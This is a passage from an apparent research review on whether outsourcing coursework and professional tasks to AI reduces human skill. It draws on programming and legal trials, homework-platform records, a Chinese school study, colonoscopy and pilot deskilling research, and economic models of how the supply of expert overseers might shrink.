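The quiz covered finding and diagnosing errors, reading code to see what it does, and understanding the concepts behind the library. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code, since an AI or a web search can easily correct faulty syntax. The gap between the groups was widest on errors and narrowest on reading. Both groups had seen plenty of code, but the developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. A programmer trained with AI might therefore follow what a program does but not see why it fails, which is a weakness in a reviewer. The researchers hadn't planned this breakdown, and it is based on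 a handful of questions of each type.

They also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant.

| How developers used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
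| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The lowest scorers wrote code themselves and had the assistant debug it. They scored below those who had the assistant write everything, and they also took the longest. A university that banned AI from writing code but allowed it for debugging might therefore let students skip the most useful part of the exercise. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because each row of the table covers just two to seven people. Developers who were already struggling would also have had more errors to ask about, which could explain the low scores.

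In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After sterner warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and recorded everyone's screen. Liu and colleagues asked their online participants not to use outside AI, and any who did would have distorted the results in a direction that is hard to predict.

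### Novices and experts

The developers were experienced programmers but beginners with Trio. A trial of patent lawyers tested people at different levels in their own field. Autor's registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, was to give lawyers an AI tool for drafting and critiquing patent claims and train them to use it. The newsletter The Signal reports that 133 lawyers at 11 American firms took part for three months.

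The quality of lawyers' work with the AI tool rose by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after ninety, and junior lawyers gained most. On a later test without AI, lawyers who'd had the tool outperformed the control group by 0.32 standard deviations overall and 0.45 among seniors. Juniors showed no such gain on this test. More of them did well than in the control group, but more also did badly.

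The researchers think people may need a foundation of expertise before AI help can turn into lasting skill. A senior lawyer reading an AI's draft can see that it defines an invention too narrowly, or notice a phrase better than her own, and remember it next time. A junior may accept the draft without noticing either. If so, AI could widen the gap between experts and people trying to become experts. But the researchers randomized the tool, not seniority, and senior lawyers differ from juniors in their cases and their freedom to rewrite a draft, as well as in what they know. Splitting 133 people by rank also leaves small groups.

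On average, the juniors neither gained nor lost skill, but their results became more spread out. This matters for premise 4 because a firm that promotes only its best juniors might end up with more good candidates than before, provided it can tell them from the others.

Some novices have benefited from using AI. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz describes a randomized trial in which law students who used AI early in a task did better later, even without it. The blog Midwest Frontier AI adds that the comparison group also used AI, but only at the end, so the trial can't show how either group compares with students who had no AI. The researchers warned that skills may still atrophy with long-term AI use.

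Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, found that AI narrowed the performance gap between adults with more and less education. The gap persisted in a follow-up exercise without AI, although Contractor and Reyes note that the less educated group kept some of its gains. Similarly, AI evened out practice scores but not exam scores in the Turkish trial. An employer who saw only AI-assisted work would underestimate the gap between more and less educated people.

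### How long the effects last

Most of these trials tested people almost immediately. The Turkish exam followed the practice in the same session, and the programmers took their quiz straight after coding. Testing this early can overstate or understate the harm from AI. The loss of persistence that Liu and colleagues measured might be gone by the next morning, in which case their trials would overstate the harm. But psychologists have found that practice that feels difficult often produces longer-lasting knowledge, an effect they call desirable difficulties. If AI removes the difficulty, the harm might appear only after people have had time to forget.

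A trial by Barcaui, which Fan summarises, had the longest delay before testing. Its 120 students studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or in the traditional way. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower. The Middlebury students were still slightly ahead after one week, but the two trials differed in too many other ways to show whether the benefit turns into a loss between day 7 and day 45. To establish that, one research team would have to test the same students at several points.

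No trial has lasted the years it takes to become an expert such as a radiologist or a senior engineer. The patent lawyers had their tool for three months, and the four Turkish sessions covered about 15% of one semester's mathematics. Small effects could add up over years of training or disappear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI use leaves a student knowing 3% less than she should at the end of each of eight terms. If the losses multiply because each course builds on the one before, she finishes with 0.97⁸, or about 78%, of the knowledge she would otherwise have had. If each course goes back over what she missed, she finishes only 3% behind.

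A trial that could tell these outcomes apart would have to keep half of its students from using AI for most of a degree. This would be hard to enforce, since a quarter of Shen and Tamkin's paid volunteers used AI during an hour when they were supposed to work without it.

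## Course and platform records before and after ChatGPT

Universities, schools and homework platforms keep records that span years, much longer than any of the trials, and show what students do when no researcher is watching. But nobody assigned students at random to outsource their work, so researchers need another way to estimate how the students who did would have performed if they hadn't. Every such method relies on assumptions that may be false.

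### Copied homework before AI

In the mid-2000s, physics students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did homework in an online system that recorded when they opened and answered each problem. In *Patterns, correlates, and reduction of homework copying*, Palazzo, Lee and colleagues (2010) used these times to infer who had copied. They assumed that a student had copied if she entered every part correctly in less time than an average student would need to read the problem and type the answers.

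According to The Tech's *MasteringPhysics copiers are more likely to fail 8.01T* (2010), 51% of students in the autumn 2003 course copied less than a tenth of their problems, and 10% copied more than half. This last group scored 1.3 standard deviations lower on the final exam than students who copied little or nothing, a drop that would take an average student into the bottom tenth of the class. They had done about as well as everyone else on a first-day test, so weaker preparation doesn't explain the gap.

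Lack of effort might explain why students who copied homework did worse on exams. *Homework copying can turn As into Cs, Bs into Ds*, from MIT News, reports that two nights before a deadline, students who copied little had finished about half of the assignment, while those who copied more than 30% of their problems had finished about 15%. Students who start late probably revise less too. But copying algebra problems was associated with worse results only on similar exam problems, and had no significant relationship with how much students learned about concepts. Young-Jin Lee, one of the researchers, told MIT News that this strongly implies that copying caused the decline, because the copiers did learn the topics on which they hadn't copied.

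Lee's argument is good evidence that the copiers missed practice they needed. It doesn't show that they would have practiced if they had been unable to copy, since a student with an hour left before the deadline might have handed in nothing. MIT's later changes offer some evidence on this point. Over three years, the physics department introduced classes with more personal contact, made copying harder in the software, and brought in letter grades for one course. Copying fell from about 11% of problems to under 3%, and fewer students failed, though better teaching alone could have reduced the failures.

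The MIT records also help check surveys of cheating, because Palazzo and colleagues detected about 50% more copying than students admitted to in an anonymous questionnaire.

Response times can mislead if students can see the problem somewhere else first. *The benefits of completing homework for students with different aptitudes* (2013) used records from the same software at the US Air Force Academy. The problems came from the textbook, so a student could solve one on paper before opening it online. Among the weaker students, average time per problem was unrelated to exam scores.

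Smartphones later made answers easier to look up. Arnold Glass and Mengxue Kang of Rutgers University studied 2,433 students there over eleven years. According to the Fordham Institute, the students took a short online quiz as homework after each lecture and three in-class exams each semester. The share of students who scored lower on the exams than on the homework rose from 14% in 2008 to 55% in 2017, according to Rutgers. Glass and Kang concluded that many more students were getting no benefit from their homework.

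That measure alone can't support the conclusion. A student who used to score 70 on homework and 75 on the exam might now look up the answers, score 90 on homework and still get 75 on the exam. She would count toward the 55% even though she learned as much as before.

The exam grades are better evidence. In Rutgers' *A Quick Google Search May Help Homework but Harms Grades*, Glass says that students who look up their homework answers score between half a letter grade and a full letter grade lower on exams. Some of the gap may come from weaker motivation, since these students chose to look up the answers. Glass doesn't object to students checking answers online after committing to their own, because he thinks they are then likely to remember the correct ones.

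*Argus* (2026) makes a similar comparison for AI, using software that scores students' homework for signs of AI use. In spring 2026, the correlation between those scores and midterm results was about −0.52, so the scores accounted for roughly 27% of the variation in results. The correlation with final exam results was weaker, at −0.31. The relationship has strengthened over time, partly because early semesters had little suspicious homework. The correlation would also appear if struggling students turned to AI more often; in the case of copying, the first-day test at MIT helped to rule out a similar explanation.

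### Less time on problems that paste into a chatbot

Rismanchian and colleagues studied AI use without observing it, by comparing two kinds of problem in 3.2 million records from ALEKS, the publisher McGraw Hill's mathematics platform. The records cover mid-2015 to mid-2025 and courses from Grade 5 to College Algebra. A student can paste a word problem, such as one about mixing two solutions, into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems require the student to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen, so there is no text to paste.

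After ChatGPT's release, college students' times on word problems fell by about 2.8% a quarter relative to their times on graph problems, which stayed stable. A general improvement in students' speed at mathematics, or a change in McGraw Hill's software, should have affected both kinds of problem. Over eleven quarters the relative fall compounds to 26.9%, with a margin of error from 19% to 34%. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5. This fits the explanation that students were using AI, since older students do more of their work alone.

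The comparison assumes that the gap between the two kinds of problem would have stayed the same without ChatGPT. But the time college students took on word problems, relative to the other kind, had been rising slowly each quarter. When Rismanchian and colleagues adjusted for this trend, the estimated fall grew to 35.8%.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much practice students outsourced, which surveys of how many students cheat can't provide. If an outsourced problem takes a tenth of the usual time and nothing else changed, students must have outsourced about 14% of word problems to produce the 26.9% fall. This share is ln(0.731)/ln(0.1), because the researchers averaged the logarithms of the times. If an outsourced problem takes a quarter of the usual time, the share is about 23%. Either share is a substantial minority of the practice, and it covers only the kind of problem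 that is easiest to outsource.

Outsourcing may also disrupt the practice that students still do themselves. ALEKS uses their answers to estimate what they have mastered, so if a student pastes in correct answers, the software may move her on to topics she isn't ready for.

### Scores with and without supervision

A second set of records comes from the ALEKS placement test, which more than 400 American colleges and universities use to decide which mathematics course a new student can take. Some students take it at a testing centre under human supervision and others take it remotely. Students typically take the test once, practise on the platform and then take it again.

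Rismanchian and colleagues used the second attempt to see what students had retained. The software chooses most questions according to a student's earlier answers, so a change in scores could reflect a change in the questions. The researchers therefore used only the extra questions that the software assigns at random, about one in every 30. This left 6,698 supervised responses and 3,223 unsupervised ones. Response times came from a larger set of 12.2 million answers.

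| Word problems relative to graph problems, after eleven quarters | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | no change | −11.6% |
| Odds of a correct answer | −25% | +85% |

Students hadn't become faster at word problems in general, because the speed-up disappeared when someone was watching. The odds of a correct answer also fell by 25% under supervision (odds ratio 0.75). If 70% of students would otherwise have answered correctly, about 64% would do so under supervision.

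The margin of error for the odds ratio runs from 0.56 to 0.98, so in this example the share could have fallen to anywhere between 57% and just under 70%. The researchers also randomly relabelled which questions were word problems to see how often chance alone would produce a result this large. It did so in 5.6% of trials, or 2.7% when they swapped labels only between questions of similar difficulty. The paper's evidence for a decline is therefore much weaker than its evidence that students spent less time.

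Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI is the only plausible explanation for both changes in the odds. A new curriculum or a weaker intake of students would move scores in the same direction with and without supervision. But the two changes could have separate causes. Students who consult a chatbot during an unsupervised test will do better on word problems whatever they learned beforehand, but this does not explain the decline under supervision.

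The pandemic is one possible cause of the decline. The retention records begin in the third quarter of 2020, so they cover only about two years before ChatGPT, all during or soon after the disruption to schools. If that disruption left later students with weaker reading skills, they would lose more marks on word problems than on graphs. Results on the two kinds of question followed similar trends before ChatGPT, but two years is a short time to establish that. AI use during practice still seems the most likely cause, because the decline affects the same kind of problem that students had been spending less time practicing.

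The drop in practice time and the placement test results come from different students, so the records can't show that an individual used AI, practised less and then forgot the material. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, and Rismanchian has been an intern there. The company doesn't obviously benefit from a finding that students may be learning less from its exercises, but anyone who wants to check the finding has to request the data from the team.

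### Pupils in a Chinese county

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, tracked both homework and exam results for 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of those enrolled at nine schools in one county in central China. The education bureau supplied up to 30 months of homework scores, homework times and monthly closed-book exam results. In June 2025 it asked pupils when they had first used generative AI, after teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps. About 80% had started by then, up from almost none in 2022.

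| Outcome | Full effect of starting to use AI | When the full effect appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% | about six months |
| Time per assignment | from 64 to 45 minutes | about six months |
| Monthly closed-book exams | −20% | about six months |
| High-school entrance exam | −24% | about two years |
| College entrance exam | −18% | about two years |

The method compares the change in pupils' results after they start using AI with the change over the same months among pupils who never use it. Suppose a pupil starts using AI in March and her exam average falls from 100 in February to 82 in August, while the average for non-users falls from 100 to 99. The estimated effect is −17 points. Because pupils started in different months, an unusually hard exam in one month can't explain the whole pattern.

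The method assumes that users' results would have changed in the same way as non-users' if they had never started using AI. Before they started, the two groups' exam scores moved in parallel and differed by only about 0.2%. But something else could have gone wrong in a pupil's life around the time she started using AI. Gabriel Demombynes, in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, gives the example of children whose results drop and who start using AI to cope after their parents leave to find work elsewhere.

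Strömberg and colleagues reply that a 20% fall over six months is extremely rare without AI, and happened to only five pupils who weren't using it. If family crises often caused such falls, they should have been visible in 2022 and 2023, when few pupils could use AI to cope. This convincingly rebuts the idea that crises explain the whole effect, though they could still explain part of it. It is harder to rule out that a pupil decides to stop working and downloads a chatbot for that purpose. Her AI use would be partly a result of her loss of effort, although without AI she might have had to keep doing some of the homework.

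The effect on the monthly exams is 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for education research. Demombynes compares it with a gain of 0.31 in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria. Part of the difference is statistical, because averages over seven to nine subjects vary less between pupils than marks in a single subject. The loss in mathematics alone was 0.84 standard deviations. As a percentage, it is close to the 17% loss that Bastani and colleagues found in their Turkish trial.

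The effect is surprisingly large for the time involved. Pupils saved between 2.2 and 2.8 hours a week on homework, only 5% to 6% of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework teaches more per hour than other study, that pupils who outsource it also learn less from lessons, and that they probably outsource other schoolwork too. These explanations are reasonable but untested. Demombynes wants to see studies elsewhere, and until they exist, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

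The entrance exam results are less certain than the monthly ones. Pupils sit each exam only once, so the researchers couldn't check whether users' and non-users' results had followed similar trends before the users started using AI. The average loss among all pupils who had started using AI was about 7% on each exam. The figures of 24% and 18% apply to the few pupils who had started at least two years earlier, and they had used much weaker AI models for much of that time.

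Still, the timing helps show whether small losses build up over years, which short trials leave open. The loss on monthly exams stopped growing after about six months. The loss on entrance exams took longer to reach its full size, probably because those exams cover several years of material and a pupil who had outsourced for only one semester still knew what she had learned earlier.

The loss five months after pupils start using AI has also declined, from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025. The same decline appears among pupils who had all started in October 2022, so a change in who uses AI doesn't explain it. Pupils or teachers may be adapting.

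Most of the damage seems to come from pupils outsourcing their homework to AI. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished their homework in under 50 minutes, faster than almost anyone who didn't use it. They got high homework marks but very low exam marks. Pupils who reported using AI for an hour a week or less lost about 5% on the exams, while those who reported five hours or more lost 30%.

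Commentators disagree about how to interpret the AI users who kept up their homework time and did as well on exams as non-users. *The 50 percent problem*, in the newsletter buildcognitiveresonance, quotes a Google researcher who argued that AI users do as well as non-users or better when study time is equal. The newsletter's author objects that equalising study time removes the main way AI does harm. Strömberg told the author that, more than five months after starting to use AI, only four pupils ever spent more than 65 minutes on an assignment. Pupils also chose how long to work, so the comparison can't show that making the other AI users work longer would restore their learning.

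The top third of pupils by earlier exam scores lost 24% on the monthly exams, compared with 16% for the bottom third. Universities recruit mostly from the top third, so the pupils most likely to become doctors or engineers may be losing the most. The losses were around 22% in science and mathematics and 27% in politics, geography and other social sciences, so technical subjects were affected too. But these are school pupils with years of study left, and they might catch up.

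### Course grades and chat logs

The largest university records contain grades, which measure learning poorly when AI may have done some of the graded work. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined records of 138,386 students at the University of Michigan from 2016 to 2025. The researchers calculated how much of each course's final grade came from work that students could do with AI out of the lecturer's sight, such as essays and problem sets. If students were using AI in place of their own effort, grades should have risen most in courses that relied heavily on such work.

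They found no reliable rise in grades. The pandemic complicates the comparison because courses had moved towards take-home work and probably more lenient marking, then moved back at different speeds. The estimated effect of AI on grades is indistinguishable from zero if the pandemic's effects were temporary, and small and positive if they were permanent. Either way, the data rule out an average rise of more than 0.11 points on a four-point scale. A study of about 36,000 students at an Israeli university, which Zumel Dumlao and colleagues summarise, did find a rise, but only of 0.6 to 1.3 marks out of 100.

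Stable grades don't show that students learned as much as before. Suppose AI raises a student's homework mark by ten points and the missed practice lowers her exam mark by ten. If the two count equally, her course grade stays the same. Lecturers at Michigan had also been giving take-home work less weight since that weight peaked during the pandemic, which would limit any rise in grades from AI. Students' grades were as closely related to their pre-college test scores as before ChatGPT, even in the courses most exposed to AI. This suggests that grades still rank students much as they used to, but the ranking would stay the same if everyone learned less.

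The companies that run AI assistants have far more data, but it has a similar limitation. Chat logs mostly show people using expertise they already have (the stock) and reveal little about whether anyone is acquiring it (formation), a problem Fan calls the "stock–formation gap". Coursework accounts for about one in eight conversations on Anthropic's assistant. Anthropic classed about 47% of 574,740 student conversations as direct requests, in which the student gave an instruction and took the result with little further engagement. If a student asks for a statistics report, the logs show that she received one, but not whether she could write one alone a month later.

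In Fan's review, only two large datasets contained both practice and a later measure of skill. One is from ALEKS, and the other is from a competitive programming site, where signs of reliance on AI predicted smaller gains in skill among people who used it to replace their own work, but not among those who used it alongside their own work. Both sites have built-in tests or ratings, which general-purpose assistants lack. Fan proposes linking students' chat records, with their consent, to later tests taken without AI, while randomly varying whether the assistant gives them answers, hints or feedback on their own attempts.

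## Observation of working professionals and entry-level jobs

Doctors, engineers and lawyers learn much of their profession after they graduate, so a student who outsourced her coursework may still catch up. Premise 5, the claim that the loss reaches future overseers, depends on whether she does. It also matters whether experts keep their skills once a machine takes over part of their job.

### The ironies of automation

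Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator watched, ready to take over if something went wrong. Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator can change the level of a process smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. After a long period of watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. She will also probably have to take over when the process is behaving strangely, which is harder than the work she used to do every day.

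Bainbridge thought people learn how a process behaves only by using their knowledge and seeing whether it works. She expected that operators taught in a classroom without practical exercises would understand little of what they heard and remember even less. A student who attends statistics lectures but has a chatbot do the problem sets is in much the same position.

Checking the computer's decisions is also difficult. A company installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is deciding well. If the computer weighs more factors than she can, and faster, she can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues see the same problem with AI agents, citing research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed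 its tests.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators almost never get to practise. Her paper is mainly an argument and has little data on how much skill operators lose.

### Which skills airline pilots kept

Airline pilots are a good test case because they learned to fly by hand and then spent years supervising automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and counted errors large enough to matter in operation.

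| Task without the usual automation | Errors |
|---|---|
| Staying on course by hand during arrival | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Holding the assigned altitude by hand during arrival | 5 of 48 assignments |
| Finding the point at which to abandon a landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 pilots |
| Checking a faulty altimeter against the others | 5 of 16 pilots did not |
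| Avoiding a stall warning when airspeed readings were wrong | 15 of 16 pilots failed |

The pilots could still handle the aircraft, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were, what came next and which instrument to trust. All 16 said they had trained thoroughly in both hand-flying and the older method of navigation. Only two still practised flying without the autopilot and the display that shows them how to steer, and none practised the older navigation. Both skills had gone largely unused, but navigation had faded much more, so lack of practice alone doesn't explain the difference.

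Judging an AI's work is more like diagnosing a faulty instrument than steering. In the three staged failures, the pilots almost always said that something was wrong, but they had more difficulty working out what it was. An overseer who senses only that an AI's report is odd may have a similar difficulty.

Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots lost the skill because they had stopped following what the computer was doing, but inattentive pilots might make more errors on any given day even with their skills intact. The study also had no earlier test results for the same pilots. Three of the 16 did not report much initial training in dealing with puzzling instrument readings, so some of them may never have been good at it.

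Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result for hand-flying assumes that the pilots had already mastered it. So a student who outsources her practice might have no well-learned skill to retain. The paper also cites, however, a 1971 experiment in which pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. The pilots kept their handling skills, but their mental skills deteriorated significantly. Good coursework may therefore do little to preserve an overseer's judgment if her job never requires her to use it.

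### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Researchers have measured how experienced doctors perform colonoscopies without AI after they have started working with it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. The tool marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

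The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it in the three months after. The margin of error for the six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for almost 28 years on average.

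A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall, because other things changed too. Hypothetically, if doctors always find adenomas in 80% of the patients who have them, and the share of patients with adenomas drops from 35.5% to 28%, the detection rate falls from 28.4% to 22.4% with no change in skill. The patients may well have differed, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI.

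The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. They could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, notes more generally that the study does not separate AI exposure from other changes over time. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

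The examinations done with AI are a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, a lower rate than before the tool arrived, though the difference was not statistically significant. Such tools usually raise detection in randomized trials. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the tool could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation and suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors it had already made less attentive. The second explanation seems at least as likely, given what happened to the waiting lists.

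Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors probably still knew after three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have stopped searching as carefully, and could perhaps regain that habit quickly. In a published letter on the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this kind of change "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention elsewhere. They consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong, and recommend regular practice with the AI off. In the same correspondence, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more about trainees, who might learn to wait for the tool's markings and never develop a systematic search of their own. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses.

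### Later studies of the same question

A prospective Norwegian trial found that using AI had no lasting effect, positive or negative, on how often doctors detected polyps. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were relatively inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

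| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement with AI only among the inexperienced doctors. Their later rate without AI was about the same as their starting rate.

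This result conflicts less with the Polish one than it seems to. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the tool is removed. Their margin of error is also wide. For experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland.

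The trainees' results are harder to interpret. They began the last phase about a year and a half after the first, on average, and might have improved with practice. If AI had slowed their learning, that could have offset the improvement. The trial had no comparison group of trainees who never used AI, which would have shown whether this happened. Three of the seven trainees also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

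*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre, which had AI in half of its examination rooms, for three years. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had started with high detection rates improved over time, and the others showed no significant change. As in Norway, general improvement over such a long period could hide some loss of skill.

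Measuring skill by the adenoma detection rate may also hide a loss. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a 2026 letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group examined without AI. It suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, a doctor's detection rate could hold steady while she became worse at finding dangerous growths. The Polish records show no such pattern, since the number of advanced adenomas per examination without AI was almost the same before and after AI was introduced.

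*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) included a comparison group, which the Polish study lacked. Adenoma detection rose by 4.2 percentage points at 42 American veterans' facilities that received AI and fell by 0.7 points at 97 that had not yet received it. But the study measured the effect of having the tool available, and Dominitz and colleagues say the effect on unaided skill is still unknown.

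### Junior jobs and the choice of degree

A profession can also lose future experts if fewer people enter it. Fan cites two studies, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) and by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), as early evidence that junior hiring has declined at firms that adopt AI.

Such a decline does not by itself show that AI caused it. In the year it adopts AI, a software company might stop recruiting graduates because borrowing has become expensive or because it hired too many people earlier. Comparing junior with senior staff at the same company would help, since a general slump should affect both. But companies often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, so a slump could also affect juniors more. Juniors turned away by one company may also find work at another, in which case the profession loses fewer juniors than the company does.

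If AI is reducing entry-level hiring, it could be because software now does the tasks that companies used to give to juniors, which would have nothing to do with how students did their coursework. Employers might also hire fewer graduates because they no longer trust a degree as evidence of ability, and outsourced coursework could contribute to that distrust. The two explanations would look the same in hiring figures.

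Students may also avoid a subject such as computing if they expect few junior jobs in it. Students who start a four-year degree now will finish around 2030, so a fall in enrolment today would reduce the supply of experienced engineers only some years later than that.

### Separating the losses

The supply of overseers would shrink if experts lost skill, novices failed to gain it, or fewer novices entered a profession, but these problems have different causes and remedies. Outsourced coursework can't explain why a doctor with 28 years' experience finds fewer adenomas. It could directly cause novices to learn less. It probably affects the number of entrants indirectly, by making employers trust degrees less or by causing students to fall so far behind that they leave.

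Suppose 1,000 people enter a profession each year and 80% become competent, giving 800 new experts. If the number of entrants falls by 12%, the profession gets 704. If the number of entrants stays the same but only 70% become competent, it gets 700. If both changes happen, it gets 616. The first two shortfalls are almost the same size, but employers could make up the first by attracting more people. To make up the second, they would have to teach better, or recruit 1,143 people to get 800 experts and identify the 343 who had not learned the job.

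The people who stay away from computing might also differ from those who enter it. If the field loses mainly students who were attracted by high salaries and had little interest in the subject, a larger share of those who remain may do their own work. If it loses strong students with plenty of other choices, the fall in numbers will understate the shortage of experts.

### Whether work can repair weak schooling

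Training at work can be very effective. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees who had done more than 140 supervised colonoscopies improved and later found more adenomas than their seniors. The trainees could not have learned this skill from essays or written exams. But they had already been through medical school, so their success doesn't show that a hospital could also teach physiology to someone who had outsourced that coursework.

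The size of the gap probably matters. A programmer who had a chatbot write her sorting exercise can spend an afternoon learning to sort a list when her job requires it. A graduate who outsourced most of three years of coursework has to learn the basics while colleagues expect her to build on them, and she may not understand their corrections. The trial of patent lawyers suggested that working with AI may also do little for people who lack a foundation.

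A graduate also has to notice what she doesn't know. Tsim and colleagues cite a study in which at least 95% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated their own performance with simulated patients. An employer could find the gaps in her knowledge by testing her without AI, but many will see only the work she does with AI.

She then needs practice and feedback, which Bainbridge regarded as the only way to develop working knowledge. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or a simulator if that was impractical. A law firm could similarly have juniors draft some contracts unaided and compare their drafts with the AI's. This takes time that AI would otherwise save the firm, and economists use models of apprenticeship to study when an employer has reason to pay for such training.

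None of these studies followed students from their coursework into employment. To do this, researchers could test new recruits without AI when they start work and again two years later. They could then compare recruits who had outsourced much of their coursework with similar colleagues who had not. If the gap between the two groups closed, premise 5 would be much weaker for that profession. The researchers would also need to track who left or never found a job, because if the weakest recruits dropped out, the gap would appear to close even if nobody had caught up.

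## Economic models of how expertise is passed on

Until researchers follow students into their careers, we have to rely partly on economic theory to judge whether the loss reaches future overseers. A model can't show that expertise will decline, but it can show which assumptions lead to a decline and what would have to be true to avoid one. The models below concern trainees at work, and none includes students who have a chatbot do their assignments. Most of them would represent outsourced coursework as poorer preparation for a first job.

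### Routine work as training

Catalini and colleagues start from two costs that apply to any task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power grows and as companies record more of what their staff do. The cost of checking the result is harder to reduce, because it depends on people:

cost of checking = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience.

The time it takes to learn the outcome of a task ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for an investment. Employers will pay only a limited amount for checking, so as automation gets cheaper, more tasks become cheap to hand to AI but too expensive to check.

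The experience in this formula also changes over time:

growth in experience = δ × schooling^γ × (routine work + σ × simulated practice)^(1−γ) − *d* × experience.

Here *d* is the rate at which experience fades, γ is the weight of theory relative to practice, and σ, between 0 and 1, is how closely simulated practice resembles real practice. The constant δ only sets the scale. Because schooling and practice multiply each other, more of one can't fully replace the other. If γ is one half and trainees get a quarter of the practice they used to, they gain experience half as fast and would need four times as much schooling to make up for it. With no practice, they gain no experience. A company that automates its routine work therefore saves money now but has fewer people who can check the AI later, an effect called the missing junior loop.

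Catalini and colleagues see simulated practice, such as mock trials for lawyers, as the main solution. Much coursework already works like this. A student writes a program to sort a list of names for what she learns from writing it, even though nobody needs the list. But the equation counts hours that people spend practising, and a student who has a chatbot prepare her side of a mock trial has spent none. Outsourced coursework will also do more harm if companies automate the work that juniors used to learn from, because graduates will have fewer chances to catch up.

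The result assumes that people learn to check work mainly by doing that kind of work themselves. Shen and Tamkin's trial gives this some support, since the developers who worked without AI ran into more errors and did better on questions about diagnosing them. The result would not hold if people could learn from realistic simulations, or if there were a good way to teach them to check work they have never done.

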